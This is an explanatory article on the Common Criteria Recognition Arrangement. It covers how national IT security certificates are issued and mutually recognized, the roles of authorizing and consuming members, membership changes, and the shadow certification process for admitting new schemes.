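# Peer assessment of national certification schemes under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement

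## How a Common Criteria certificate is made and recognized abroad

The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA, or the Arrangement) is an agreement under which governments accept security certificates that certifiers in other countries have issued for IT products. A certificate attests that an independent laboratory has examined a product, such as a firewall or a smart card, against the Common Criteria (CC), the international standard ISO/IEC 15408. Cyprus became the 36th participant in August 2025, according to *News and Events*, the list of announcements on the Arrangement's official Common Criteria portal. Some participants issue certificates, and the rest only accept them.

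Members recognize each other's certificates partly for commercial reasons. Without recognition, a vendor that sells to several governments would pay for much the same examination several times. The members' stated aim, on their Common Criteria portal, is that certified products "can be procured or used without the need for further evaluation". Members therefore examine each other's certification bodies rather than retest each other's products. They send experts to each body once before its certificates are recognized and then about every five years. The easiest way to see what those experts examine is to follow one product from its vendor to a foreign buyer.

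### From the vendor's claims to the certificate

Suppose a German company has built a firewall, a device that controls which traffic may pass between an organization's internal network and the internet. The company wants to sell it to government agencies in Germany and Canada. Before a laboratory evaluates the device, the company writes a security target, a document that sets out the threats the product counters, the functions that counter them and how closely an evaluator should examine those functions. *Common Criteria* (1998), a bulletin from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the security target as the basis on which all parties agree what security the product offers. The laboratory will judge the firewall only against this document.

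For firewalls, the company can use a ready-made template instead of drafting its target from scratch. A collaborative Protection Profile (cPP) is a shared set of requirements and tests for one type of product, written by an international group that the CCRA has endorsed. The group for network equipment, ND-iTC (2026), has members from industry, government agencies, test laboratories and universities. In March 2026 it published a firewall module to go with its general profile for network devices. The module covers four threats: outsiders mapping the internal network, reaching servers or ports meant to be closed to them, getting around the security rules, and sending malformed packets to crash a machine. A companion document from ND-iTC lists evaluation activities that the laboratory must carry out.

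A target under this module must match the requirements exactly, so the company cannot add extra features to the evaluation. Many firewalls also filter traffic by application. If the German product has this feature, the laboratory does not evaluate it, and the certificate provides no evidence about it.

Next the company hires a laboratory, usually a commercial firm, and hands over the target, the device and its documentation. Two other bodies have already checked the laboratory by then, and the glossary of the Common Criteria (2000) text of the Arrangement keeps their roles apart. An accreditation body, an independent organization that assesses others against a recognized standard, has confirmed the laboratory's impartiality and its general technical competence. The national certifier has then licensed it, which means that the certifier has assessed its competence in IT security evaluation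 specifically. (A country may instead set up a laboratory under its own law, without accreditation, if the laboratory meets the Arrangement's requirements.)

The laboratory first checks that the security target is complete and consistent and that the firewall's claim to follow the profile is justified. It then evaluates the firewall, in as much depth as the assurance requirements in the target demand. A vendor that does not use a cPP normally picks these requirements as a package, called an Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL). EALs run from 1 to 7 and measure how deeply the laboratory examined a product. Part 5 of Common Criteria (2022) gives the details. At EAL1 the laboratory tests the product as a customer would receive it, reads the user guidance and searches public sources for known weaknesses. It can do all of this without the vendor's help. At EAL2 the vendor must supply design information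 and its own test results. At EAL4 the laboratory also studies the implementation, such as source code, and this is the highest level that a vendor is likely to find affordable for an existing product line. EAL7 requires formal, mathematical descriptions of the design, which in practice limits it to products with a narrow security function.

Common Criteria India, the Indian government's scheme, tells buyers that a higher level means only more extensive verification of the vendor's claims, not necessarily better security. Buyers easily miss this difference. A product with modest claims and an EAL4 certificate may well protect against less than one with ambitious claims and an EAL2 certificate.

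When the laboratory has finished, it sends an evaluation technical report to the certification body, or certifier, which in Germany is the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). The certifier observes evaluations in progress or reviews them afterwards, but does not repeat the tests. Under the Common Criteria text of 2000, it must ensure that laboratories work impartially, apply the standard correctly and consistently, and protect confidential information. Impartiality is a concern because the company whose product is being evaluated usually pays the laboratory. If the BSI is satisfied, it issues the certificate and a public certification report, which summarizes the results and confirms that the laboratory's conclusions fit its evidence. American officials call this step validation. A certifier, the laboratories under it and the rules they follow make up a scheme.

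The laboratory checks the vendor, and the accreditation body and the certifier check the laboratory. The certifier may be accredited itself or may derive its authority from national law. For its certificates to be recognized abroad, the other members must also accept that it complies with the Arrangement, which they determine through peer assessment.

The Canadian agency now finds the firewall on the official list of certified products. Its certificate carries the Arrangement's mark, so the agency can buy it without commissioning a second evaluation. Since June 2019, certificates move from the list to an archive five years after they are issued, according to an announcement on the Common Criteria portal.

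### What recognition means, and what it does not

The Arrangement defines recognition narrowly. When Canada recognizes the German certificate, it acknowledges that the evaluation and certification appear to have been carried out "in a duly professional manner", and it intends to give the certificate the same weight as any other recognized one. Article 5 of the Common Criteria text of 2000 explains what the phrase requires. The laboratory must be accredited and licensed, or established by law to the same requirements. The members must accept the certifier as compliant. Both must use criteria and methods that the members have endorsed. These conditions all concern organizations and procedures, so a government could verify them without testing the firewall.

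Under Article 18, the certifier's reports and the member's certificates are not an "endorsement, warranty or guarantee" of the product, and neither is another member's recognition of them. If an attacker breaks through the firewall a week after the agency installs it, the agency has no claim against the BSI under the Arrangement. The break-in would not prove that the recognition was a mistake, because a laboratory can follow every prescribed step competently and still miss a flaw.

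Article 18 also makes the Arrangement non-binding in national, international and European law. The members undertake not to enforce it in any court, and outsiders gain no rights from it, so the German vendor could not use it to sue Canada for rejecting the certificate. Members are to settle disputes by negotiation and, if that fails, before the committee that represents them all. A member that remains unconvinced may stop recognizing the certificates in question if it notifies the committee, and any member may leave the Arrangement by giving written notice. The drafters kept Article 18 when they rewrote the Arrangement in 2014. Members presumably keep their commitments because they want their own certificates accepted and because of the savings to vendors and buyers.

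### From the first agreement to the text of 2014

Before the Common Criteria, governments evaluated products against rival sets of criteria. The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote the Orange Book in the early 1980s. France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom developed a European counterpart, the Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria (ITSEC), which the European Commission published in 1991. Canada published its own criteria in 1993. That June, according to NIST, the seven organizations behind these documents pooled their efforts. They finished a first version of the Common Criteria in January 1996, used it in trial evaluations, and completed version 2.0 in April 1998.

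Eleven European states were already recognizing each other's ITSEC certificates by then, under an agreement that entered into force in March 1998, according to BSI's *European recognition of Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria (ITSEC)/Common Criteria (CC) certificates*. The agreement that replaced it, SOG-IS's *Accord SOG IS de 1999* (1999), made recognition depend on the same "duly professional manner" test.

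Canada, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States signed the first agreement on Common Criteria certificates on 5 October 1998. Contemporary accounts give the number of signatories as five or six because two American agencies, NIST and the NSA, both signed. The Netherlands had helped to write the criteria but did not sign because, as NIST's Gene Troy explained in *Common Criteria News*, it did not yet have an evaluation programme. Evidently, a country needed a working scheme to join on equal terms.

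The American government presented the signing largely as a trade measure. In Route Fifty's *U.S., four nations agree on security evaluation criteria* (1998), the deputy commerce secretary, Robert Mallett, promised vendors that they would no longer need to have a system "evaluated in one country after another". For example, a laboratory in the United Kingdom had tested Oracle's database Oracle7, the first commercial product with a Common Criteria certificate, and the US Air Force's Air Mobility Command and the British and Australian militaries were all using it.

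Australia and New Zealand joined the original five, and on 23 May 2000 Finland, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain signed in Baltimore. This brought the total to thirteen, according to NSA's *Membership in International Computer Security Arrangement Increases to Thirteen Nations* (2000). Activities under the new text began the same day. The text provided for recognition up to EAL4 and admitted governments that had no evaluation capability and wanted only to use certified products.

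According to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, by the German certifier BSI, the members ratified the arrangement's current text on 8 September 2014. This text made collaborative Protection Profiles (cPPs) central and lowered the highest assurance level that members generally recognize.

For two decades, members of the Arrangement wrote the Common Criteria and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) then published them as ISO/IEC 15408. But the 2022 edition began as an ISO standard, which the CCRA then adopted, according to the foreword to Common Criteria. ISO (2026) published a new edition of Part 5, which contains the EALs, in April 2026. The firewall module from a month earlier builds on the 2022 edition.

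### Why trust rests on the certifier

The Common Criteria and the accompanying methodology do not tell a laboratory exactly what to do in every case. A Canadian official therefore cannot rely only on comparing the German report with these documents, and also needs to form an opinion of the BSI.

The 2000 text of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement includes a passage headed "Spirit of the Arrangement", which also appears in the 2014 text. It states that information systems are so complex that even the most carefully written criteria "cannot cover every eventuality", and that applying the criteria and overseeing their application will often require expert professional judgement. The members therefore planned to build trust in each other's technical judgement and competence, and to keep their practice consistent through open discussion.

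For the firewall to be certified at EAL2, the laboratory has to show that it resists an attacker with "basic" attack potential. The laboratory has to decide what such an attacker would try, how long to keep looking for a way in, and whether an odd response from the device is harmless or the start of an exploit. A second laboratory could decide differently in good faith. The certifier is the only body in the scheme that sees the work of all its laboratories and can hold them to a common standard, so its judgement is the natural thing for other countries to examine.

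Assessing one national authority is also much less work for other governments than assessing each laboratory under it, let alone every product those laboratories evaluate, though the drafters do not mention this advantage. Route Fifty reported that in 1998 the United States already had seven commercial laboratories approved for Common Criteria work under a single national authority.

The argument has probably weakened somewhat since 2000. A cPP with compulsory evaluation activities leaves many fewer decisions to the laboratory, which is much of the reason it appeals to governments that want comparable results. But evaluation still requires judgement, especially in the search for vulnerabilities, and someone still has to make sure that the laboratory did what its report describes.

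### The committees

The members decide together, in the Management Committee, whether a certifier's judgement deserves trust. Every member has a seat on the Committee, which Common Criteria describes as a body of senior representatives. The Committee decides on admissions and on whether certifiers comply. Under the Common Criteria text of 2000, a new member or certifier needs the unanimous consent of the existing members, so one government with doubts can keep a scheme out.

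A smaller Executive Subcommittee manages the assessments for the Management Committee. Technical matters, such as new versions of the criteria, go to a separate Development Board. The Common Criteria portal's calendar for November 2020 listed three days of online meetings for the Subcommittee and the Board, and a meeting of the Management Committee the day after.

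## Members that issue certificates and members that only accept them

Half of the 36 governments on the Management Committee issue certificates that the others recognize, and half only accept them. Peer assessment applies only to governments that issue certificates or want to, because the rest do not ask anyone to rely on their certifiers.

### What each class may do and must do

Only government organizations and agencies can join the Arrangement, each on behalf of its country. An authorizing member (officially a Certificate Authorising Participant) sponsors a certification body that the other members have accepted and authorizes the certificates that body issues. A consuming member (Certificate Consuming Participant) recognizes certificates but authorizes none. Authorizing members also recognize foreign certificates, so a German agency benefits from Canadian evaluations just as a Cypriot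 one does.

*Conducting Shadow Certifications* (2020), the CCRA's procedure for assessing new schemes, calls an authorizing member a "Certificate Producing Nation". The Common Criteria portal uses the term "Qualified Participant" when discussing assessment. A scheme that applies to become a Qualified Participant goes through an entry assessment called a shadow certification. Later reassessments are called voluntary periodic assessments.

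Despite the name, a consuming member may well have laboratories and a certifier. Ukraine joined as a consuming member in June 2025. Its delegation to the Arrangement's meetings in Tokyo in April 2026 included the heads of a product certification body and a testing laboratory, according to ICTIP (2026), the state cybersecurity institute that runs both. Ukraine can decide what standing its own certificates have at home, but Canada has not committed to recognizing them.

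A consuming member's main duty is to recognize the certificates that authorizing members issue. When Cyprus joined, its Digital Security Authority said the country "will recognize Common Criteria Certificates for IT Products and Protection Profiles". Under the rules in the CCRA's *Certified Products*, members recognize certificates based on a collaborative Protection Profile (cPP) and certificates up to Evaluation Assurance Level 2 (EAL2), and they should treat a higher certificate without a cPP as if it were EAL2. Recognition does not oblige anyone to buy a certified product. Canada's national cyber security centre warns that a Common Criteria evaluation should not be the only basis for judging risk, and suggests that buyers also consider the vendor's reputation and the country of origin.

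An authorizing member has the same duty, and must also maintain a certifier that meets the Arrangement's requirements, oversee the laboratories, open the certifier to periodic assessment and supply experts to assess other schemes. The Management Committee adopted two procedures in 2006 for countries that want to start issuing certificates, and neither mentions a fee. An authorizing member's duties mostly take the time of skilled staff.

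The drafters had good reason to separate the two roles, because issuing certificates requires people who can tell whether a laboratory looked hard enough for vulnerabilities, while accepting them requires little more than a procurement policy. The text first allowed governments without an evaluation capability to join in 2000. Of the six countries that joined that year, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain now issue certificates, and Finland and Greece only accept them. Some countries therefore accept certificates as a step toward issuing them, while others want only to accept them.

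Each country has one vote in the Management Committee, so consuming members also vote on which members may issue certificates. Where admission requires unanimous consent, as it did under the 2000 text, a consuming member such as Cyprus could block a new scheme despite having no accepted certifier of its own.

Consuming governments buy the certified products, so a careless certifier harms them directly. They also have less reason to be lenient, because their colleagues on the Committee will not be assessing them in a few years' time. But they lack experience. A government that has never overseen a laboratory has to rely heavily on the report of assessors, who come from the issuing members.

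### Who belongs to which class

In January 2026 the front page of the Common Criteria portal listed eighteen authorizing members: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Malaysia, the Netherlands, Norway, Poland, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Turkey and the United States. It also listed eighteen consuming members. Eleven were European: the United Kingdom, Ukraine and nine EU states (Austria, Belgium, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Greece, Hungary and Slovakia). The other seven were Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Israel, Jordan, New Zealand and Pakistan.

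No further change had appeared on the portal by the end of May 2026. IPA's *IT Security Evaluation and Certification*, the page of the Japanese scheme, listed no newcomer after Cyprus either, but this is weak evidence because the page also omits Belgium and Jordan. The total may have risen since, as the programme of the International Common Criteria Conference in Rome included a signing ceremony for new members on 29 September 2026. The programme did not name the countries. Any that signed there would have joined as consuming members, because the Arrangement no longer admits a country directly as an issuer.

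The announcements on the Common Criteria portal give enough detail for a running count from January 2019.

| Announced | Change | Authorizing | Consuming | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | Singapore starts issuing; Indonesia joins | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| September 2019 | Slovakia joins | 18 | 13 | 31 |
| October 2019 | United Kingdom stops issuing | 17 | 14 | 31 |
| November 2022 | New Zealand stops issuing, with effect from October 2021 | 16 | 15 | 31 |
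| February 2023 | Poland starts issuing | 17 | 14 | 31 |
| March 2023 | Qatar starts issuing | 18 | 13 | 31 |
| December 2024 | Belgium and Jordan join | 18 | 15 | 33 |
| June to August 2025 | Ukraine, Bangladesh and Cyprus join | 18 | 18 | 36 |

The number of authorizing members is the same as in January 2019, because two countries left the class and two entered it. The Arrangement has grown from 30 members to 36 since then, entirely in the consuming class.

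The portal's count of eighteen authorizing "schemes" is evidently a count of countries. Australia and New Zealand shared a single certifier until 2021, and the portal must have counted both countries, since otherwise Poland would have been the eighteenth scheme in 2023 instead of the seventeenth. The Arrangement had seventeen certifiers in January 2019 and now has eighteen.

Seven of the eighteen authorizing members belong to the European Union: France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain and Sweden. Because of a change in European law, their national schemes have not been allowed to issue new certificates since the start of March 2026, according to *One year of EUCC*, a blog post by atsec, a company that runs laboratories and its own certifier. The EUCC, the Union's own Common Criteria scheme, has replaced them. The portal still listed the seven as authorizing members at the end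 of May, but vendors can no longer choose among all eighteen national schemes for a new product.

### The two-year wait

A country must spend at least two years as a consuming member before it may apply to issue certificates. The Management Committee decided this on 18 September 2006, in CCRA's *Time criteria required to transfer from a Certificate Consuming Participant* (2006). The Executive Subcommittee had proposed the rule because it believed an applicant needs experience of setting up and running a compliant scheme, and some knowledge of how mutual recognition works. In its reasoning, the Subcommittee referred to two years before a shadow certification, a less strict requirement than the one adopted. In March 2026 the portal still directed would-be issuers to the 2006 rule.

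Moving from consuming to authorizing membership can take much longer in practice. Poland was announced on the portal as a consuming member in December 2018 and as an authorizing member in February 2023, more than four years later. Ukraine cannot apply to become an authorizing member before June 2027.

Once a country has applied, a team of at least two experts tests its certifier's competence directly in a shadow certification. The fixed waiting period of two years' membership gives officials from the other schemes time to get to know the applicant, although it does not prove that the country has learned anything. This familiarity matters because the arrangement depends on members trusting each other's judgement.

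Ukraine seems to be using the time in this way. ICTIP describes taking part in the Arrangement's governing bodies as one of the conditions for becoming a member that issues certificates. Its staff attended their second round of meetings in Tokyo, where they took part in both the Development Board and the Executive Subcommittee. Members discussed the previous six months' work, revisions to working documents and cooperation with the EUCC. The smaller committees are evidently open to consuming members, though it is unclear how much say they have there.

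### The United Kingdom and New Zealand stop issuing

The United Kingdom was a founding member of the Arrangement. On 1 October 2019 its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced on the Common Criteria portal that it had stopped issuing certificates.

After reviewing its assurance services, the NCSC concluded that a national scheme was no longer "an appropriate use of its resources". It argued that effective cybersecurity takes a combination of good product development, sound architecture, situational awareness and quick responses to threats. Evaluating individual products can contribute, but the NCSC considered it less and less relevant. It saw the same trend in the limited British market for certification and limited demand from developers.

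The argument from demand is hard to assess, because recognition reduces the demand for any one scheme. A British vendor can have its product certified in the Netherlands, and the British government will recognize the result. Few applications to the British certifier might therefore mean that vendors had lost interest in certification, or that they preferred to get it elsewhere. The NCSC committed to keep recognizing certificates as providing "a level of confidence" in the products.

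New Zealand, which had run the Australasian Certification Authority jointly with Australia, gave up its authorizing status so that its membership class would better reflect the effort it was putting in. Australia kept the authority and changed "Australasian" to "Australian" in the programme's name. The Common Criteria portal announced the change on 1 November 2022, about a year after it took effect.

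Neither announcement withdrew any earlier certificate. Under the five-year rule, a British certificate from September 2019 would have stayed on the official list until September 2024, or longer with an extension. The BSI still names the United Kingdom as a country whose certificates it recognizes, but its page is undated and may be old. Every certificate that either country authorized is now more than five years old, so only those with an extension can still be on the official list.

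When the British certifier closed, buyers who held its certificates lost the body that could answer questions about them and keep them up to date. Australia, New Zealand's former partner, could still do both for Australasian certificates. A vendor with a British certificate presumably had to turn to another country's scheme when it changed its product.

Both countries kept their vote. The NCSC also promised to keep helping to write cPPs for technologies that interest the United Kingdom, and to contribute to the underlying ISO standards. These documents determine what laboratories test, so British officials can still influence evaluations everywhere without overseeing any. But they gave up a practising certifier and the day-to-day experience that makes an official useful as an assessor of other schemes. Any loss of influence is therefore likely to be gradual and informal.

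### Why issue, and why only accept?

A government that only wants to buy evaluated products is better off accepting certificates than issuing them. It names a responsible agency, commits to recognizing other members' certificates, and can then use those issued by eighteen other countries.

In 2006, two consuming members that wanted to start issuing certificates asked whether a country could have several certifiers, or purely commercial ones. The Management Committee refused both in CCRA's *Multiple CBs within one country / Commercial CBs* (2006). It doubted that a commercial certifier could license and oversee laboratories competently, resist financial pressure, protect confidential information, afford as much oversight as a government body could, and take part in shadowing other schemes. A government that decides to issue certificates takes on all of this work itself.

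Governments that seek authorizing status hope to help their own industries. ICTIP expects it to win international recognition for Ukrainian certificates and help Ukrainian products enter foreign markets. The second benefit is limited because, as Canada's cyber security centre points out, recognition gives developers access to the global market wherever they have their products certified. A Ukrainian vendor with a certificate from another member's scheme can already present it to Canadian buyers. A domestic scheme would mainly spare the vendor from working with a foreign certifier, perhaps in a foreign language, and from showing confidential design documents abroad. Avoiding these difficulties could determine whether a small software company seeks a certificate at all.

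Issuing certificates may also give a member influence. India has been an authorizing member since September 2013, and in 2026 it became chair of the Development Board for a term ending in 2028, according to Onmanorama's *India assumes chair of Common Criteria Development Board (CCDB)* (2026). A country with a working scheme has the specialists to fill such a post. But the United Kingdom's plans after 2019 suggest that a country can have a say in technical matters without issuing certificates if it keeps enough experts.

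On one reading, consuming members free-ride. They use certificates that other governments' certifiers vouch for, have an equal vote on who may issue them, and bear almost none of the cost of oversight. The British withdrawal fits this reading well. The NCSC no longer pays to run a scheme, and British agencies can still buy certified products on the same terms as before. Every other authorizing member could give up its scheme for the same reason, and if enough of them did, there would be no certificates left to recognize.

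The other reading is that consuming members supply the demand that makes certificates worth having. A vendor pays for an evaluation in order to sell its product, and each additional government that accepts the certificate makes the expense easier to justify. Another consuming member also adds very little to the issuers' workload, because the number of periodic assessments depends on the number of schemes. Eighteen schemes on a five-year cycle need three or four assessments a year, however many other governments rely on their certificates.

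So far, the record fits the view that consuming members create demand for certificates better than the view that their free-riding drives issuers out. The number of consuming members rose from 12 to 18 while the number of authorizing members held steady, and we would expect the latter to fall if free-riding were driving issuers out. But joining obliges a country only to accept certificates, not to require them from its suppliers, and a member that never requires them adds little demand. Even the United Kingdom, which is among the largest economies in the consuming class, has a limited market, according to the NCSC.

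The group of issuing schemes has also lost experience, even though its size has held steady. A scheme that had issued certificates since the 1990s closed, and the schemes that became issuers in 2023 had only just passed their own entry assessments. Free-riding could therefore weaken the Arrangement well before the number of issuers falls, because fewer experienced people would be left to assess the other schemes.

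## Shadow certification: how a new national scheme is admitted

In a shadow certification, certifiers from other members assess the new scheme. They follow the applicant's staff through evaluations those staff have overseen and judge whether this oversight meets the Arrangement's requirements.

Annex G of the Arrangement covers the application and the assessors' report, and a CCRA operating procedure gives the detailed steps. The latest available version of the procedure, 2.5, dates from 12 November 2020. In October 2026, the CCRA portal's list of official documents, *Publications*, still included the procedure and showed no replacement.

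### The application and the team

After at least two years as a consuming member, a country may write to the chair of the Management Committee and ask for its scheme to be found compliant. It must agree to pay for the assessment, supply a long list of documents and submit two product evaluations for review.

The applicant pays all the visiting team's costs, whether or not its application succeeds. The procedure gives no figure. Vendors likewise pay the laboratories that evaluate their products, but the risk of bias is smaller here. The Executive Subcommittee coordinates the team and the Management Committee approves it, so the applicant cannot shop around for lenient assessors, and it must pay even if the assessors fail it. The cost may still deter a small government, which has to host at least two foreign experts for up to two weeks with no assurance of admission.

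The documents, which must be in English, include the certifier's quality manual, the legal basis of its authority, its certification procedures, its rules for licensing laboratories and its methods for keeping them impartial and consistent. The applicant must also describe any national laws that affect evaluations or recognition, and declare that no present or imminent law would give it, or the products it certifies, an unfair advantage. A law requiring government agencies to buy only domestically certified products would presumably violate this condition, however good the certifier is.

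The team has at least two members. Each must have worked as a certifier for two years and know how laboratories obtain accreditation in their own country. The CCRA also strongly recommends that they have taken part in an earlier assessment. Other CCRA members may send observers, apparently to train them as future assessors. Observers see the same documents as the team but do not have to help write the report. If more than four people would visit, the applicant must first confirm that it has room for them. The team leader can make a qualified observer a full team member during the visit if the applicant does not object.

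### Which evaluations the team reviews

The applicant proposes at least two evaluations and, for each, briefly states what the product is, how far the work has progressed, and which cPP or EAL the vendor is aiming for. Within a week the assessors choose what to review.

The CCRA's procedure is inconsistent about how many evaluations the team reviews. Its overview says the visit includes "at least two Scheme evaluations", but in a later passage the team selects one of two candidates, and in another it reviews "at least one". In some places the team makes the choice, and in others the Executive Subcommittee does. It is also unclear whether the evaluations must be finished. The applicant promises to submit completed ones, but elsewhere it is enough that the laboratory has analysed most of the evidence and the certifier has done significant work. The procedure's document number dates from 2004,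 so these inconsistencies are probably left over from successive revisions.

The CCRA most likely means that the team reviews one evaluation in depth and consults others as needed. Under the CCRA, if a single evaluation does not show every certification activity or a fair sample of the certifiers, the team must ask for information about the other candidate evaluations.

An applicant scheme may offer two further evaluations completed in the previous 12 months. If the team has time to review them and finds them compliant, the scheme may issue recognized certificates for those products. This gives vendors a reason to use a scheme that is not yet recognized, and it may give the assessors more evaluations to review.

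The applicant proposes the candidates, so it can submit its best work and leave out evaluations it oversaw badly. The CCRA limits this choice a little by requiring an evaluation without a cPP to cover enough security functions and assurance requirements to allow a meaningful assessment.

A new scheme usually has far fewer than ten evaluations to choose from. NASK's *Certificates*, the list of Polish certificates, has one from 2021, the year of Poland's assessment, and the others date from July 2023 onwards. When two candidates are nearly all the work a scheme has done, it can hardly hide its failures. But the certifier has had plenty of time for each evaluation and knew that foreign experts might read its comments. Assessors cannot observe how it performs with a dozen vendors waiting and new staff in place until the first periodic assessment at the earliest.

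### What the assessors read

The team begins reading the scheme's policies about four weeks before the visit. It looks at how the certifier trains its staff and assigns them to projects, handles conflicts of interest, records technical decisions and keeps its laboratories consistent. If the scheme cannot share a sensitive document, it must provide the necessary information in another form, such as a redacted copy. The team leader sends an agenda at least a week before arriving.

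The visit lasts up to two weeks, during which the assessors may see every evaluation document the certifier used and sit in on its meetings with the laboratory. The security target shows what the vendor claimed, and the laboratory's work plan shows what it intended to examine. The assessors can compare the plan with the effort the laboratory actually spent, if those figures are available. Observation reports show the problems the laboratory raised, and the technical reports give its results. The certifier's comments and internal records, along with the minutes of meetings, show what the certifier questioned and how each issue was settled.

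If the laboratory had noted that the firewall let a malformed packet through, and the vendor had replied that such packets never occur in normal use, the assessors would check how the certifier responded. A competent certifier would have challenged the reply, since attackers do not limit themselves to normal use, and would have recorded why it was eventually satisfied. If the certifier had made no comment on the laboratory's finding, the assessors would have good grounds for a non-conformity.

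The assessors would not resend the packet. According to the CCRA, they "should not independently review the work of the evaluation facility", because accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, covers that work. They may judge only whether the laboratory's documents let a certifier tell if it followed the proper method. A report would therefore fail if it recorded only that all tests passed, even if the laboratory had tested the firewall perfectly, while a detailed and plausible report could pass even if the tests had missed a serious flaw.

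The restriction exists partly because a few visitors could hardly repeat a full evaluation in two weeks. It also follows the Arrangement's principle that members examine only each other's certifiers.

### The checklist

An annex to the procedure contains a 28-item checklist. The assessors mark each item "yes", "no" or "inconclusive" and note their evidence. They must complete the checklist before the shadowing starts, and then use the visit to see whether the certifier follows its own procedures.

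To ensure impartiality, the certifier must have permanent staff who answer to a senior executive and are free from the influence of anyone with a commercial or financial interest in the certification. A certifier that borrows its staff from a laboratory or a vendor would fail this requirement. The team also checks that the certifier discloses how it is funded, which could reveal that it depends on a company whose products it certifies.

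The certifier must keep records complete enough for an outsider to trace each certification, and must retain them for at least five years. A certifier that settled technical disputes by telephone without recording them would fail, even if it had settled them correctly. The assessors also need these records to shadow a certification.

The certifier's policy for licensing laboratories must include its own requirements for their security and for their evaluators' technical competence. Under the checklist's guidance, "a mere reference to ISO/IEC 17025" is not enough, so a certifier that accepted any accredited laboratory without checking whether its staff could find vulnerabilities would not meet this requirement. The test is not very demanding, though, because the certifier only has to describe how it determines that laboratories are competent, and the team does not check the laboratory separately.

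The team checks for leaks of confidential information by asking to see all complaints the scheme has received about the certifier. A vendor might have complained that its source code had reached a competitor, which the team could not learn from the confidentiality policy.

The certifier must also have a documented procedure for withdrawing certificates and must announce withdrawals in its public list of products. A new scheme may never have withdrawn a certificate, so it could easily overlook the need for a procedure. It would then have no agreed way to respond if it discovered that it had certified a product based on a faulty evaluation.

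An applicant can save some of this work by obtaining accreditation in its own country under ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for organizations that certify products. The assessors may then use the results when they check the requirements for certifiers, which make up 23 of the 28 items. The other five concern the laboratories. Much of the evidence may therefore come from an organization in the applicant's own country. In that case, the foreign assessors contribute independent evidence mostly by reviewing actual evaluations.

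### The verdict and the vote

At the end of the visit the team and the scheme go through a list of non-conformities, try to agree that each is factually correct, and discuss how to resolve them. Any disagreement goes into the report. If the assessors disagree among themselves, they record a majority and a minority opinion.

The report gives one of three verdicts:

- **Compliant:** the scheme meets all the requirements.
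- **Conditionally compliant:** the scheme must correct the non-conformities that the team found.
- **Non-compliant:** the scheme has not met the requirements and has not shown that it is capable enough of certifying Common Criteria evaluations.

A scheme may correct some faults during the assessment team's visit. The team records the faults and takes the corrections into account, so a "compliant" verdict does not mean that the team found nothing wrong.

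The team leader delivers the report to the Executive Subcommittee within a month of the visit, and the Subcommittee's chair informs the scheme. The scheme then has 30 days to propose corrections and six months to make them, while the team leader monitors progress. The six months run from the chair's notification according to one passage of the CCRA's procedure, but another could be read as starting them after the 30 days. The procedure provides no appeal against a "non-compliant" verdict and sets no waiting period before a new application.

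Once the Subcommittee agrees that the scheme has resolved every finding, the chair of the Management Committee sends the final report to all members and opens a 75-day ballot. The scheme becomes an issuer if consent is unanimous.

### How long admission takes

If everyone uses all the time allowed, the fixed periods from application to vote add up to 175 days: two weeks to acknowledge the application, two weeks to answer it after the Subcommittee has met, four weeks of preparation, a two-week visit, a month for the report and 75 days for the ballot. Six months of corrections bring the total to nearly a year.

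Waiting for meetings takes additional time. The Common Criteria portal announced meetings of the Subcommittee for April and November 2020, which suggests that it meets about twice a year. (It then cancelled the April meeting because of COVID-19, so an application that arrived that spring could have waited until November.)

The table follows an imaginary country that joins on 1 January 2027, applies as soon as it can and needs the full six months for corrections. It assumes that the Subcommittee meets in mid-April and mid-October and schedules the visit for July.

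| Step | Time allowed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Joins as a consuming member | | 1 January 2027 |
| Applies to issue certificates | After at least two years | 1 January 2029 |
| Committee chair acknowledges the application | Two weeks | 15 January 2029 |
| Subcommittee considers it | Next meeting | 16 April 2029 |
| Subcommittee chair replies with a date | Two weeks | 30 April 2029 |
| Team starts reading | About four weeks before the visit | 4 June 2029 |
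| Team visits | Two weeks | 2 to 13 July 2029 |
| Team leader delivers the report; chair notifies the scheme | One month | 13 August 2029 |
| Scheme proposes corrections | 30 days | 12 September 2029 |
| Scheme completes corrections | Six months from notification | 13 February 2030 |
| Subcommittee agrees that nothing is outstanding | Next meeting | 15 April 2030 |
| Ballot closes | 75 days | 29 June 2030 |

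The country starts issuing recognized certificates three and a half years after joining. If the verdict were "compliant", the Subcommittee could discuss the report in October 2029 and the ballot could close six months earlier, by the end of December 2029.

### Singapore, Poland and Qatar

Singapore was faster than the imaginary country. The Common Criteria portal announced it as a consuming member on 29 June 2016 and as an issuer on 12 January 2019. If it waited two years before applying, its application took at most 197 days, which would have left hardly any time for corrections or for waiting between meetings.

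Alternatively, the Committee may have counted Singapore's earlier years in the Arrangement toward the waiting period. That membership ended in June 2015, when Singapore's Infocomm Development Authority withdrew because it could not fund and staff its CCRA work at a level it considered satisfactory. A shadow certification would not necessarily reveal a similar problem in future, because the checklist covers how a certifier obtains its funding but not how long its government will keep paying.

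By the time Singapore became an issuer, a different agency, the Cyber Security Agency (CSA), had set up the certifier, according to CSA's *SCCS Updates*. Tech Wire Asia reported that the country had one approved laboratory. Assessors are supposed to examine how a scheme keeps its laboratories consistent with each other, but with a single laboratory they could have examined only the certifier's plans for doing so.

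In Poland the certifier is NASK, a state research institute. The portal announced Poland as a consuming member on 6 December 2018, so it could apply from December 2020. According to NASK's *About us*, a team of experts audited NASK in 2021 for both the CCRA and SOG-IS, the European recognition agreement. The team confirmed that NASK met the requirements for issuing certificates.

NASK does not identify the evaluations that the team reviewed. The only certificate on its list from that period is for a product evaluated at EAL1, the lowest level. NASK made its decision on that product on 28 June 2021, and one of its certification reports, probably for the same product, refers to an application dated 28 January. If this was the main evaluation under review, the assessors saw NASK oversee a fairly simple evaluation. In July 2023, five months after Poland became an issuer, NASK approved a product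 at EAL4, a much more demanding level. Recognition is capped at EAL2 for products without a cPP, which limits how much other members have to take on trust from a certifier with so little experience.

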